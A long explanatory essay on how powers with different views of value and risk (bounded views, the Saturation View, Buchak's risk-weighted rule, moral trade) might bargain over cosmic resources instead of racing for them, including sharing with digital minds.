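This is a serious objection to difference-making views as accounts of what makes the universe better. It has less force against someone who thinks that people have a special responsibility for what they bring about. That person could regard a guaranteed contribution of 10 galaxies as a success, whatever the aliens have done. But they would have given up the impartial outlook that leads many people to value distant galaxies.

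### Counting good and bad

Futures on a cosmic scale will probably contain some suffering, and Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways for a bounded view to weigh it. Separate counting applies the curve to the total amount of good and to the total amount of bad, then subtracts the second result from the first. Joint counting subtracts the bad from the good first, then applies the curve once.

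If goods and bads are counted separately, a future is surprisingly easy to spoil. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star achieves just over half of the possible value, and that the same amount of bad does equal harm. A civilisation then settles all 10²² stars and puts every star but one to excellent use. The good is worth nearly all of the possible value, but the one bad star subtracts more than half, so the future achieves less than half. It is worse than a utopia around one star with nothing bad in it. One star in 10²² is the same proportion as about four millionths of a cent in today's global wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion.

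They add that there may be no limit to how bad a future can be, because it seems that greater scale or worse suffering could always make a terrible future twice as bad. This can undo the effect that an upper limit on value has on bargaining. Suppose that a tiny share gives a power all the good it wants, worth 1, but that harm counts in proportion to its amount. If the rival ran everything, it would cause harm worth −10. A race that the power has a 50% chance of winning is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10), or −4.5. A settlement that gives the power a share s is worth 1 − 10(1 − s), so the power refuses any share below 45%.

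The power insists on such a large share because its rival cannot misuse the galaxies that the power controls. If the settlement banned the harmful uses everywhere and both sides could rely on the ban, a tiny share would be enough. For a power with these values, rules about what each side may do with its galaxies could matter far more than how the galaxies are divided.

Joint counting is less demanding because enough good can compensate for a great deal of bad, but it makes small changes matter too much. If a future contains a million galaxies of bad lives and just enough galaxies of good lives to balance them, joint counting ranks it as no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star turns it into a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, and they conclude that an excellent future is easy to achieve on only a narrow range of bounded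 views. A power has reason to bargain, however, if it thinks a guaranteed share is better than the race, even if that share falls short of an excellent future. The problem of the single bad star therefore does not by itself rule out a deal.

### The Saturation View

MacAskill has since proposed a theory in which the limit comes from the value of variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), an early draft of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds with equally large populations. In one, people lead excellent lives of many different kinds. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first.

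MacAskill thinks the varied world is better than the world of copies, but two standard principles together imply the opposite. If everyone in the varied world were raised to the level of its happiest member, some people would be better off and no one would be worse off, so by the Pareto principle the change would be an improvement. The improved world would have the same number of people at each level of well-being as the world of copies. By the second principle, two worlds that match in this way are equally good, so the world of copies must be better than the original varied world. MacAskill therefore accepts these principles only for comparisons in which the types of lives or experiences stay the same.

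The theory calculates the value of a world in four steps:

1. Place every possible type of experience on a map, with similar types close together.
2. Let each good experience add intensity to its own point on the map and to a small area around it, in proportion to how good it is.
3. Convert the intensity at each point into value with a curve that flattens towards a ceiling.
4. Add up the value across the map, do the same for bad experiences, and subtract the second total from the first.

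MacAskill compares the map to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. The first few experiences of a given type brighten their area considerably, while the trillionth copy makes almost no visible difference. In a simplified version with nine cells, a cell lit at intensity x has a value of x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and no cell can exceed 1. Copies of a single type can light at most six cells, which keeps their total value below 6, while the value of a varied population can approach 9.

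The theory avoids fanaticism because the map as a whole has a finite upper limit. It also gives a reason to stop trading with the devil. Once a world is rich and varied enough, the only way to get ten times as much well-being is to add near-copies of what it already contains, and these are not worth the extra risk.

The theory also partly avoids the choice between the two kinds of limit. It evaluates the whole universe, but aliens use up only the parts of the map that their experiences cover. If alien experiences are very different from ours, humanity's galaxies keep their full value. If infinitely many civilisations have already filled the map, humanity can add at most an infinitesimal amount, and MacAskill admits that this "may well be the world we live in".

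Sceptics can explain the appeal of variety without giving it value in itself. A varied society learns more, and creating many kinds of lives is a sensible hedge for people who do not know which kind is best. MacAskill replies that the world of copies still seems worse after allowing for both points, and that few people offered an extremely long life would choose to repeat the same perfect experience forever, even if they could never get bored. But valuing variety does not require a ceiling, because the value of copies could grow like a logarithm, with ever smaller gains and no limit. MacAskill adds the ceiling partly because it leads to a more attractive theory.

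The map raises similar doubts. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* points out that the map needs a lot of structure, including how similar any two types of experience are, how much space each type takes up and how much value it can contribute. MacAskill allows that this structure may rest only on our moral judgements about which kinds of variety are worth having. If so, the theory can organise those judgements but gives little independent evidence about where the limit lies.

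A commenter on a shorter version of *The Saturation View* posted on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether the map is finite. If minds can run ever more complex computations, the number of distinct experiences may be unlimited. A sufficiently large population whose intense joys barely outweighed its intense suffering could then be better than any number of wonderful lives. The formal version of the theory prevents unlimited growth in value by assuming that the total value available across the map is finite. That assumption needs its own defence, and it implies that if there are endless types of experience, most of them must count for very little.

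MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to this view concerns suffering. If the disvalue of bad experiences also has a limit, then in a world that already contains enough suffering of some kind, one new, barely positive life can outweigh a vast amount of additional suffering of that kind. If it has no limit, the view again leads to fanaticism, because a tiny chance of a sufficiently large amount of suffering can outweigh an almost certain utopia.

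Whether someone who holds this view would settle for a small share depends on how quickly the map fills up as resources increase. MacAskill suggests that a nearly ideal world might need trillions of trillions of types of experience, and says, as an illustration, that each type might need trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to its ceiling. Bringing every type halfway would then take about 10⁶⁰ experiences. On Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, 10²² stars could produce about 3 × 10⁶³ one-second experiences in a billion years, or 3,000 times that number. With the curve from the simplified version, and experiences spread evenly over the map, the reservation share against an even gamble would be about 0.03%.

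With 10 billion biological humans per star instead, the same stars would produce only about 3 × 10⁴⁸ experiences. Almost all possible experiences would remain unrealized, so each galaxy would add nearly as much value as the last. The same person would then demand half the universe, unless the rival's galaxies would also contain good lives. On this theory, good lives of unfamiliar kinds add value whoever creates them, so the future could still have value if a rival with different tastes won.

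## Risk aversion about moral value itself

Under Lara Buchak's rule for choosing between gambles, risk-weighted expected utility, a power can turn down a gamble on the universe while still valuing the last galaxy exactly as much as the first. The rule could therefore give a linear valuer a reason to settle that doesn't depend on value having an upper limit.

### Buchak's rule, step by step

The rule builds up the value of a gamble from the bottom:

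1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, and start with the value of the worst.
2. Take the gain from the worst outcome to the next one up, and find the probability of doing at least that well.
3. Convert this probability into a weight with a risk function, r, then multiply the gain by the weight and add the result.
4. Do the same for each further gain until you reach the best outcome.

The function r rises from 0 for an impossible gain to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the rule gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², every uncertain gain gets a weight smaller than its probability.

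Suppose a power has a 50% chance of getting nothing, a 30% chance of half the galaxies and a 20% chance of all of them. Its chance of getting at least half is 50%, and its chance of getting everything is 20%. The risk function squares these chances, giving weights of 0.25 and 0.04. The gamble is therefore worth 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5, or 14.5% of the total, although its expected value is 35%. With this risk function, a gamble is always worth the average of the worse result from two independent plays, because the chance that both plays reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does.

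In a race at even odds, two such rivals each value a 50% chance of everything the same as a guaranteed 25%, which leaves half the total to bargain over. At odds of 60 to 40, they need at least 36% and 16% to accept a deal, and at 90 to 10 they need at least 81% and 1%. They can still agree when both are quite overconfident, such as when each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. When the race also carries the extinction risks from the earlier worked case, the share left to bargain over grows from 11% to 59%.

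*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) describes a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais that gives Buchak's rule much of its appeal. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory can't fit both choices, whatever utilities it assigns to money. Buchak's rule can, because it lets a one-point drop in the chance of winning matter more when it turns a certainty into a risk than when it lowers the chance from 11% to 10%.

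Buchak thinks there is a limit to how much caution is reasonable. Mogensen reports her suggestion that someone may care five times as much about the bottom half of the possible outcomes as about the top half, but not much more. At that limit, a 50% chance of getting everything is worth as much as a guaranteed sixth of the total. Two rivals with this degree of caution, each with a 50% chance, would therefore have two thirds of the total to bargain over.

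### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

The same rule has a disturbing implication for a future that could turn out very badly. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers four outcomes and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The risk function is r(p) = p^1.5, which is less risk-averse than p². With this function, a power would accept about 35% of the universe for certain instead of an even chance of all of it. The last column gives each outcome's weight under Buchak's rule.

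| Outcome | Value | Probability | Weight when r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people live in bliss for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| 10 billion people live in misery for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

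Pettigrew then compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, painlessly. The probabilities of the other outcomes change in proportion. Bliss is 100 times as likely as misery, so a donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years in expectation. But under Buchak's rule misery has almost five times the weight of bliss, and the same donation is equivalent to losing about 9 million happy years. A moderately cautious total utilitarian should therefore give to the Quiet End Foundation.

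This conclusion holds for any initial probability of extinction, but it is sensitive to other numbers. Pettigrew finds that it fails at this level of caution if art, knowledge and other goods make the blissful future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It also fails if the chance of the miserable future is 1 in 30 million instead of 1 in 10 million, and nobody can estimate that chance to within a factor of three.

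Greaves and MacAskill claim that risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes. This is correct when extinction is the worst outcome that carries much weight, whereas Pettigrew's result depends on giving much weight to an outcome worse than extinction.

A power that wants to settle may not welcome this result, because the risk aversion that leads it to settle can also lead it to favour the Quiet End Foundation. If its risk function is p^k, Pettigrew's figures favour the Foundation whenever k is above about 1.41. This includes every power with such a risk function that would accept a guaranteed share of less than about 38% of the universe over an even chance of getting all of it.

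With a different risk function, one conclusion can hold without the other. Suppose r gives probabilities up to 50% half their normal weight and then rises in a straight line to 1. An even chance of everything is still worth a quarter, but the blissful future now has over 30 times the weight of the miserable one, so the Happy Future Fund wins easily. Pettigrew's result depends on how r treats tiny probabilities, whereas the value of a race at even odds depends on r at 50%. A power can therefore be cautious about the race without favouring extinction, although it would need to justify that particular curve on grounds other than convenience.

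Pettigrew does not recommend giving to the Quiet End Foundation. Many readers will think the argument refutes total utilitarianism, or consequentialism, and others will conclude that the decision rule is wrong. Pettigrew is unsure which conclusion to draw and writes, "I confess, I don't know."

### Choosing on behalf of other people

A second argument in the same paper is meant to apply even to people who are not cautious themselves. In its example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope without time to consult the others. They all agree on how good the summit would be and how bad a fall would be, but three of them are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that the attitudes of cautious people deserve extra weight when a choice could harm them. Most people are risk-averse, and future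 people probably will be too, so perhaps everyone should choose cautiously on their behalf. Buchak goes further, holding that decisions mainly affecting future people should be very cautious because we don't know what risks those people would accept.

Mogensen objects that a total utilitarian cannot use this argument. Suppose that two people each have a well-being of 5, and that a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. If both follow Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², each values the toss at 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. Respecting their attitudes to risk therefore means not tossing the coin. But the toss is certain to raise total well-being from 10 to 11, so a total utilitarian has to toss it. Pettigrew combines people's attitudes into a single risk function and applies it to the total, which also means tossing the coin against both people's wishes. Respect for their attitudes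 to risk can't justify that procedure.

The far future adds another difficulty, because most future people will exist only if events turn out a certain way. Mogensen argues that a person has no level of well-being in outcomes where they never exist, so there is no fact about how good a gamble on the future is for them. One possible solution is to work out how good the gamble is for each person assuming a particular population exists, then combine the results across all possible populations. In one of Mogensen's examples, this procedure lowers a gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.55 just because one outcome gains a person whose life is worth living.

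One could instead consider only people who will exist whatever happens, but then respect for risk attitudes has few implications for the far future. It may still matter in a race for the universe, because the people alive today exist however the race ends, and most of them would presumably not want anyone to gamble with their lives. This reason for restraint is based on what we owe to those people, not on the total value of the galaxies, so a total utilitarian who wants to settle because of risk has to rely on their own risk aversion.

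### Expected utility and changes of plan

Many consequentialists would reply that morality requires maximising expected utility, even if prudence allows other rules. But this requirement still permits risk aversion about moral value. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory only require someone to maximise the expectation of some increasing function of value, which can be as concave as they like. A power whose utility is the square root of moral value obeys all the axioms. If losing is worth nothing, it settles for the same share as a power that follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p².

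Ruling out both powers requires an argument specifically about moral choice, such as Harsanyi's. If everyone affected is risk-neutral about their own well-being, a planner who is cautious about the total will sometimes overrule all of them. Pettigrew answers that maximising expected total well-being also overrules unanimous wishes when people have different attitudes to risk. That is true, but it does not explain why a planner should be more cautious than everyone they are choosing for.

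Buchak's rule can also lead a power to change its mind without learning anything surprising. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival's AI programme will collapse and leave the power with everything. If the programme survives, the power must choose between an even race and a guaranteed 30%. If it plans ahead with r(p) = p², it intends to race, because racing gives it a 75% chance of everything overall, which is worth 0.56, while planning to accept the 30% is worth only 0.48. If the programme then survives, the race is worth 0.25 and the power prefers the 30%. Before the news, it would have refused any share below about 42%, but afterwards it accepts anything above 25%. Someone who maximises expected value would refuse any share below half at both times.

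A rival that understood this would wait before making an offer. The power could protect itself by choosing the best overall plan in advance and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. But resolute choice exposes Buchak's rule to a different objection.

### Many gambles instead of one

*Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019) argues that Buchak's rule gives nearly the same advice as expected utility theory once people consider their choices together. Its example is a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Buchak's rule seems to explain this well. With r(p) = p², one bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, but 100 bets together are worth more than $4,000. Even three bets are worth taking.

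But life is a long series of gambles. If Samuelson's colleague expects to face many more bets like this one and sticks to his plans, he should accept each one, including the first. Thoma allows that he could refuse if he considered each bet in isolation or abandoned his plans. His choices would then depend on how he happened to describe the situation, and the risk function would no longer represent a stable attitude.

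This argument has little force in a race for the universe. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* shows that cautious rules can still differ from expected value when the stakes of a decision are particularly high, or when few decisions remain. If rivals competed for the galaxies in 100 independent contests at even odds, a power with r(p) = p² would trade its chances in all of them for a guaranteed share of about 47% of the total. A decisive strategic advantage settles the fate of every galaxy at once, so good and bad luck cannot cancel out, and the same power would still accept a guaranteed 25% in place of an even chance at everything.

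### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Uncertainty about how much value exists elsewhere in the universe could lead a risk-averse agent to choose almost as a risk-neutral one would, even where repeated gambles cannot. Tarsney starts from the principle of stochastic dominance, which compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value. Buchak's rule respects this principle for any strictly increasing r, and so does expected utility theory with any increasing utility function.

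Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and some chance, p, of saving two lives. Expected value favours the gamble if p is above 25%. Looked at alone, it never dominates doing nothing, because it might make things worse. But someone who cares about the total good in the world is also uncertain about the rest of that total. For any target total, two extra lives would lift the world past it in about twice as many situations as one death would pull the world below it. If they are 95% sure that the rest of the total lies within 500 lives of some central estimate, the gamble dominates doing nothing once p is above 25.2%, and no degree of risk aversion can justify refusing it.

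The effect is much weaker for gambles with a small chance of success. If the gamble might save 2,000 lives instead of two, it has the higher expected value when p is above 0.025%, but it dominates only when p is above 0.3%. Tarsney's principle therefore lets people refuse some fanatical gambles that they would have to take if they maximised expected value.

The effect on a race depends on how uncertain a power is about the good that exists elsewhere, relative to what is at stake. The table below assumes even odds, r(p) = p² and the same type of probability distribution as in Tarsney's example. It measures uncertainty by the width of the middle half of the distribution, in units of one fully settled accessible universe.

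| Uncertainty about the good elsewhere | Reservation share | Left for two such rivals to bargain over |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 45% |
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 10 | 49% | 2% |

In the last row, an even race stochastically dominates any guaranteed share below about 48%, so the result is not specific to Buchak's rule. A power that cares impartially about the whole universe has to gamble almost like someone who maximises expected value, however much it dislikes risk. This effect comes from uncertainty about how much good exists elsewhere, so a known amount would make no difference.

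Tarsney thinks this uncertainty amounts to at least a billion lives. That would be enough to settle many disputes between charities, but it is negligible compared with billions of galaxies. The uncertainty could also be far larger, since cosmologists know of no upper limit to the size of the universe, and nobody knows how common other civilisations are or whether life in them is good or bad. Risk aversion about total value can still justify settling for a quarter if a power feels sure that no other civilisations exist, but it can't justify accepting much less than half if the power takes seriously the possibility of vast numbers of aliens, happy or miserable.

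### Fear of making no difference

A power can escape this conclusion by caring about its own contribution instead of the total. It then accepts a quarter whatever it believes about aliens. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, suspect that many donors are cautious about their own contribution. People often divide their donations between charities, or prefer global health to reducing extinction risk, because they worry that their money will achieve nothing. Aversion to bad outcomes for the world does not support that worry, since a single donor's gift hardly changes how risky the world's future is.

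Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude is not true benevolence, because it violates stochastic dominance, just as a limit on the value of humanity's own contribution does. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world with a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. One project adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 25. The second project is better for the world, because both projects give a 50% chance of 10, but the second gives a 50% chance of 25 rather than 20. But someone who applies r(p) = p² to their own contribution values the second project at only 6.25 and chooses the first.

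Groups of such people can do even worse. In another example, two donors each choose between a safe project that saves slightly fewer than two lives and a risky one that saves either four or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will succeed, so if both donors choose the risky project, they save four lives for certain. But each worries about being the one who fails, so both choose the safe project and together save fewer than four. With r(p) = p², both would choose the safe project even if each safe project saved only slightly more than one life.

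A race has the same structure, because exactly one side wins unless everyone dies. Suppose two teams of total utilitarians would run the future equally well. The future would be equally valuable whichever team won, so they have nothing to insure against. Yet if each team counted only the galaxies it settled itself, both would accept a deal that gave each a quarter of the galaxies and left the other half empty. Between rivals with opposed values, the fear of achieving nothing is a more understandable reason to accept a deal, but it is still a concern about one's own role. Greaves and colleagues do not go so far as to call such concerns immoral.

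### When the rival's victory is worse than extinction

Impartial caution therefore favours a settlement mainly for powers that are fairly sure about the rest of the universe, and only if the settlement protects them from the outcome they fear most. So far, that outcome has been getting nothing. Suppose instead that a future run by the rival is worth −1, the power's own future is worth 1, and extinction is worth 0. If r(p) = p² and the odds are even, the race is worth −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5. A guaranteed quarter of the galaxies is worth the same, 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, because the rival would misuse the rest, so the power's reservation share is still 25%. But extinction would be better than either the race or that settlement.

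This reverses the effect of danger on bargaining. If the race has a 20% risk of extinction, the value of the race rises to −0.48, because extinction replaces some of the cases in which the rival wins. The power then demands 26% of the galaxies in a perfectly safe settlement instead of 25%, and with a 50% risk it demands 31%. It would need half the galaxies to prefer the settlement to extinction. If the treaty instead reliably stopped the rival from creating misery, so that the rival's galaxies were worth nothing instead of less than nothing, the power would prefer any share to both the race and extinction.

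## Moral trade between linear valuers and easily satisfied actors

A power that accepts fewer galaxies in return for a ban on misery in its rival's territory trades something it values less for something it values more. Rivals can make such trades without agreeing about ethics, as long as they care about different things, or care about the same things to different degrees. Most of the bargains discussed so far involve two powers with the same attitude to resources, but a linear valuer has much more to gain from trading with a rival that is easy to satisfy.

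### Trade between people who disagree about ethics

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) introduces the idea with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more valuable. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and several hundred dollars more a year go to a cause Paul cares about.

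Ord defines moral trade as trade that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign are not engaged in moral trade, because they trade only because their needs differ. In a pure moral trade, both sides think the result is morally better. In a mixed one, a party may gain only money or comfort, as when someone pays a stranger to become a vegetarian.

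Even direct opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts largely cancel out, so both would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can still work if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each will value the two gifts together at $500 to their own cause. Each should still agree to the trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own lobby.

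Both parties to a moral trade must judge it better than what would happen without it. Sometimes no single option meets this condition. Ord describes two people who could achieve more by working together, but who would each rather work alone than on the other's project. Suppose each scores working alone at 10, joint work on their own project at 24, and joint work on the other's at 8. Either joint project would be worse for one of them than working alone, but a coin toss between the two is worth an expected 16 to each. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose could compensate the other, perhaps by redirecting some donations.

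Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria needs to know whether Paul is keeping to his diet, and inspections or money held in escrow can help with this factual trust. She also needs to know that he would not have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and contracts cannot provide it, since even Paul may not know what he would have done. Consequentialists are also harder to trust because, under most forms of consequentialism, they should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not harm their reputation. Many linear valuers are consequentialists, so their trading partners have good reason to insist on enforcement.

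Moral trades can also make the world worse in the view of people outside the deal, and they can reward bad behaviour. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay them to stop. Ord doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers wherever they thought the offers did more harm than good. This reply is less reassuring about outright threats, because a victim cannot prevent them by declining to trade.

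### One galaxy for the many

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a moral trade. Suppose most people think a common-sense utopia would achieve most of the possible value, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia, while the utilitarians used all the other reachable galaxies as they thought best. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so the utilitarians would give up one part in 20 billion of what they want. The majority would also lose little, because it thinks more galaxies would add little value.

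Dividing the galaxies in proportion to population would be much worse for the utilitarians than trade, and hardly better for everyone else. If utilitarians made up 1% of the population, they would receive 1% of the galaxies and so 1% of the value they hoped for. Trading with the other 99% could multiply that almost a hundredfold.

The minority needs something to offer in return, which could be safety. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that linear valuers should be more willing to trade guaranteed resources near Earth for larger holdings far away, where someone else may already have arrived. It predicts that people with diminishing returns will trade most of their resources to linear valuers.

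Counterfactual trust is a problem here too. If the majority would have left the distant galaxies alone anyway, the utilitarians gain nothing in return for what they give up. A majority that understands this has a reason to pretend that it wants those galaxies.

The division also works only if neither group strongly objects to what the other does with its share. People who are content with one galaxy for themselves may still be horrified by billions of galaxies full of simulated bliss, or by simulated minds that suffer. For them, the deal would also have to cover how the distant galaxies are used.

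### One linear power and one logarithmic power

A settlement is still possible when one party values resources linearly. In the earlier race between a linear and a logarithmic power at even odds, any deal that gives the linear power between 5,000.5 and 9,900 of the 10,000 units is better for both than racing.

An even split falls just outside this range and gives the linear power no reason to agree. To make a deal attractive, the logarithmic power has to accept clearly less than half. If it takes 2,000 units, it still gets 20 times its certainty equivalent, while the linear power gets 60% more than it expects from racing. But a government that insists on parity, out of pride or fear of a stronger neighbour, could lose a deal that would have served its material interests very well.

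A standard rule from bargaining theory, proposed by John Nash, selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. Here it gives the linear power about 8,620 units and the logarithmic power about 1,380. The logarithmic power therefore gets almost 14 times the minimum it needed, even though it is easy to satisfy.

The table shows how the range changes with the odds.

| Linear power's chance of winning | Linear power needs | Logarithmic power needs | Left to bargain over |
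|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,001 units | 3,981 units | 50% |
| 25% | 2,501 units | 1,000 units | 65% |
| 50% | 5,000.5 units | 100 units | 49% |
| 75% | 7,500 units | 10 units | 25% |
| 90% | 9,000 units | 2.5 units | 10% |

The two powers have the most to bargain over when the linear power has about a 25% chance of winning. Even with a 10% chance, the linear power could get as much as 60% of everything, because its rival would rather have a secure 40% than a 90% chance of the whole. When the linear power is far ahead, its rival has little to offer.

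On average, this mixed pair loses by waiting to learn who is ahead, while two linear powers do not. Suppose the odds are even today, and tomorrow the linear power's chance will turn out to be either 25% or 75%, with equal probability. The amount left to bargain over is about 4,900 units today but will average about 4,495 tomorrow.

### Linear valuers as insurers

The two sides can benefit from their different attitudes to risk even if they are not rivals. Forethought's paper on early agreements gives the example of Annie and Bob, who will each own half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 or 20 units of resources. The total might depend, for example, on whether governments auction stars to private owners. Annie values resources linearly, and Bob values them logarithmically. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the total is 200, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if it is 20.

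| | If the total is 200 | If the total is 20 | Expected holdings | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 44 | about 35.5 |

Bob gives up 11 units on average but is still better off by his own standards, because he loses less if things go badly. Annie takes on his risk in exchange for compensation, as an insurance company would.

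Annie could go further and promise Bob all 10 of her units when the total is small. He would then be willing to pay her up to 50 when it is large, which would raise her expected holdings to as much as 75. She could not insure him beyond that, because she would have nothing left to give. The gains therefore depend on how much the linear party owns in the bad case as well as on how much risk it will accept.

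If Annie simply wants to own as many stars as possible, this is ordinary trade. It becomes moral trade in Ord's sense if she values stars linearly because of her ethics and Bob does not. Forethought suggests such deals could be good from an impartial point of view, because they give people with impartial aims more influence in the worlds with the most to influence.

Bob may also be wrong about what he will want. Forethought warns that someone might sell their claim to future resources because they cannot imagine needing it, and later discover moral or selfish uses for it. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that people whose ordinary wants are met may value further resources linearly. Someone who would settle for a modest fortune today, because it would transform their life, may bargain much harder once they have one.

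### Small shares of a very large economy

Insurance of this kind could also be public policy. In discussing how to allocate the gains from superintelligent AI, Bostrom and colleagues note that nobody knows who will build it, or where. Since most actors have rapidly diminishing returns to wealth, a scheme that redistributes some of the gains would generally be to their advantage before the outcome is known. The same is true of power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Bostrom and colleagues also argue that fairness requires sharing the benefits with everyone who bears the risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI.

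Economic growth makes it cheaper to provide that share. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size (about six doublings), 5% of output would pay for a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone. A rich enough state could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life for 0.1% of its output. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% would then matter less than whether it gave anything. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity.

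They apply the idea to satiable values. If such a value has a little support, and people object to it only because of the resources it would use, it should get the small share it needs. For example, a planner who cares mostly about giving consumers cheap meat and only slightly about animals may allow factory farming in a poor society, but will discourage it once society is rich enough.

The planner becomes more generous because consumption has diminishing returns, but a linear valuer does not. For a total utilitarian, giving up a thousandth of all resources always means losing a thousandth of the possible value, however rich the world becomes, and a thousandth of the reachable galaxies is 20 million galaxies. Because the fraction is small, a weak reason to give it up may be enough, such as doubt about one's own ethics or an earlier promise. But a linear power that has already won everything,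 and has neither, gains nothing from being generous. Satiable groups therefore have a much better chance of getting their small share while they still have something to trade for it.

### Sharing with digital minds

A similar compromise may be possible between humans and artificial minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They argue that digital minds could qualify in many ways. Such minds might need fewer resources to survive, think thousands of times faster than humans, experience more intense pleasure or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy. In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

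If everyone complied perfectly with simple utilitarianism, humans would have to give all their resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once people were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with two alternatives: giving everything to humans, or giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because 0.01% of such a rich world would be far more than humanity has today.

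If each side saw no value in the other's preferred outcome, a coin toss between the two extremes would be worth 50% as much to each side as its own preferred outcome. The compromise is worth nearly twice that to both. It is also generous compared with the galaxy division, since 0.01% of the reachable galaxies is 2 million galaxies.

Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be hard to maintain. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, so an equal basic income might fall below what a human needs to survive, and equal voting rights would soon give the copies control of the government. A lasting compromise would probably require limits on copying. They think these limits need not be discriminatory, since societies would presumably restrict human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

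They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. This raises the question of whether it is wrong to design minds to consent to human privileges. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to accept their parents' institutions, even if the children grew up content.

### Would a partly utilitarian AI be good enough?

An advanced AI may not have to be purely utilitarian to achieve much of the total well-being a utilitarian wants, because it could compromise between competing values. If an AI used about half the reachable universe for utilitarian ends, about half for some other aim with no diminishing returns, and a few planets for ordinary human values, a total utilitarian would consider the result about half as good as a fully utilitarian future. If all the competing values were easy to satisfy, the result could be nearly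 as good as a fully utilitarian future.

An AI with mixed values also seems more likely to exist, since its developers would face pressure from colleagues and governments with different views. If the mixed AI would achieve half the possible value and is more than twice as likely as the pure one, it accounts for more of the expected value. Developers who intend to build a mixed AI give their rivals less reason to race, because losing to them would be less of a disaster.

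The argument depends on what "partly utilitarian" means. An AI that settled 10 billion happy biological humans around every star would give some weight to well-being everywhere, but on Bostrom's estimates, that future would hold only about a quadrillionth as many lives as one devoted to simulations. A total utilitarian who counts simulated lives fully would therefore need the AI to set aside a large share of resources for the most efficient use, because a slight utilitarian influence on every decision would achieve very little.

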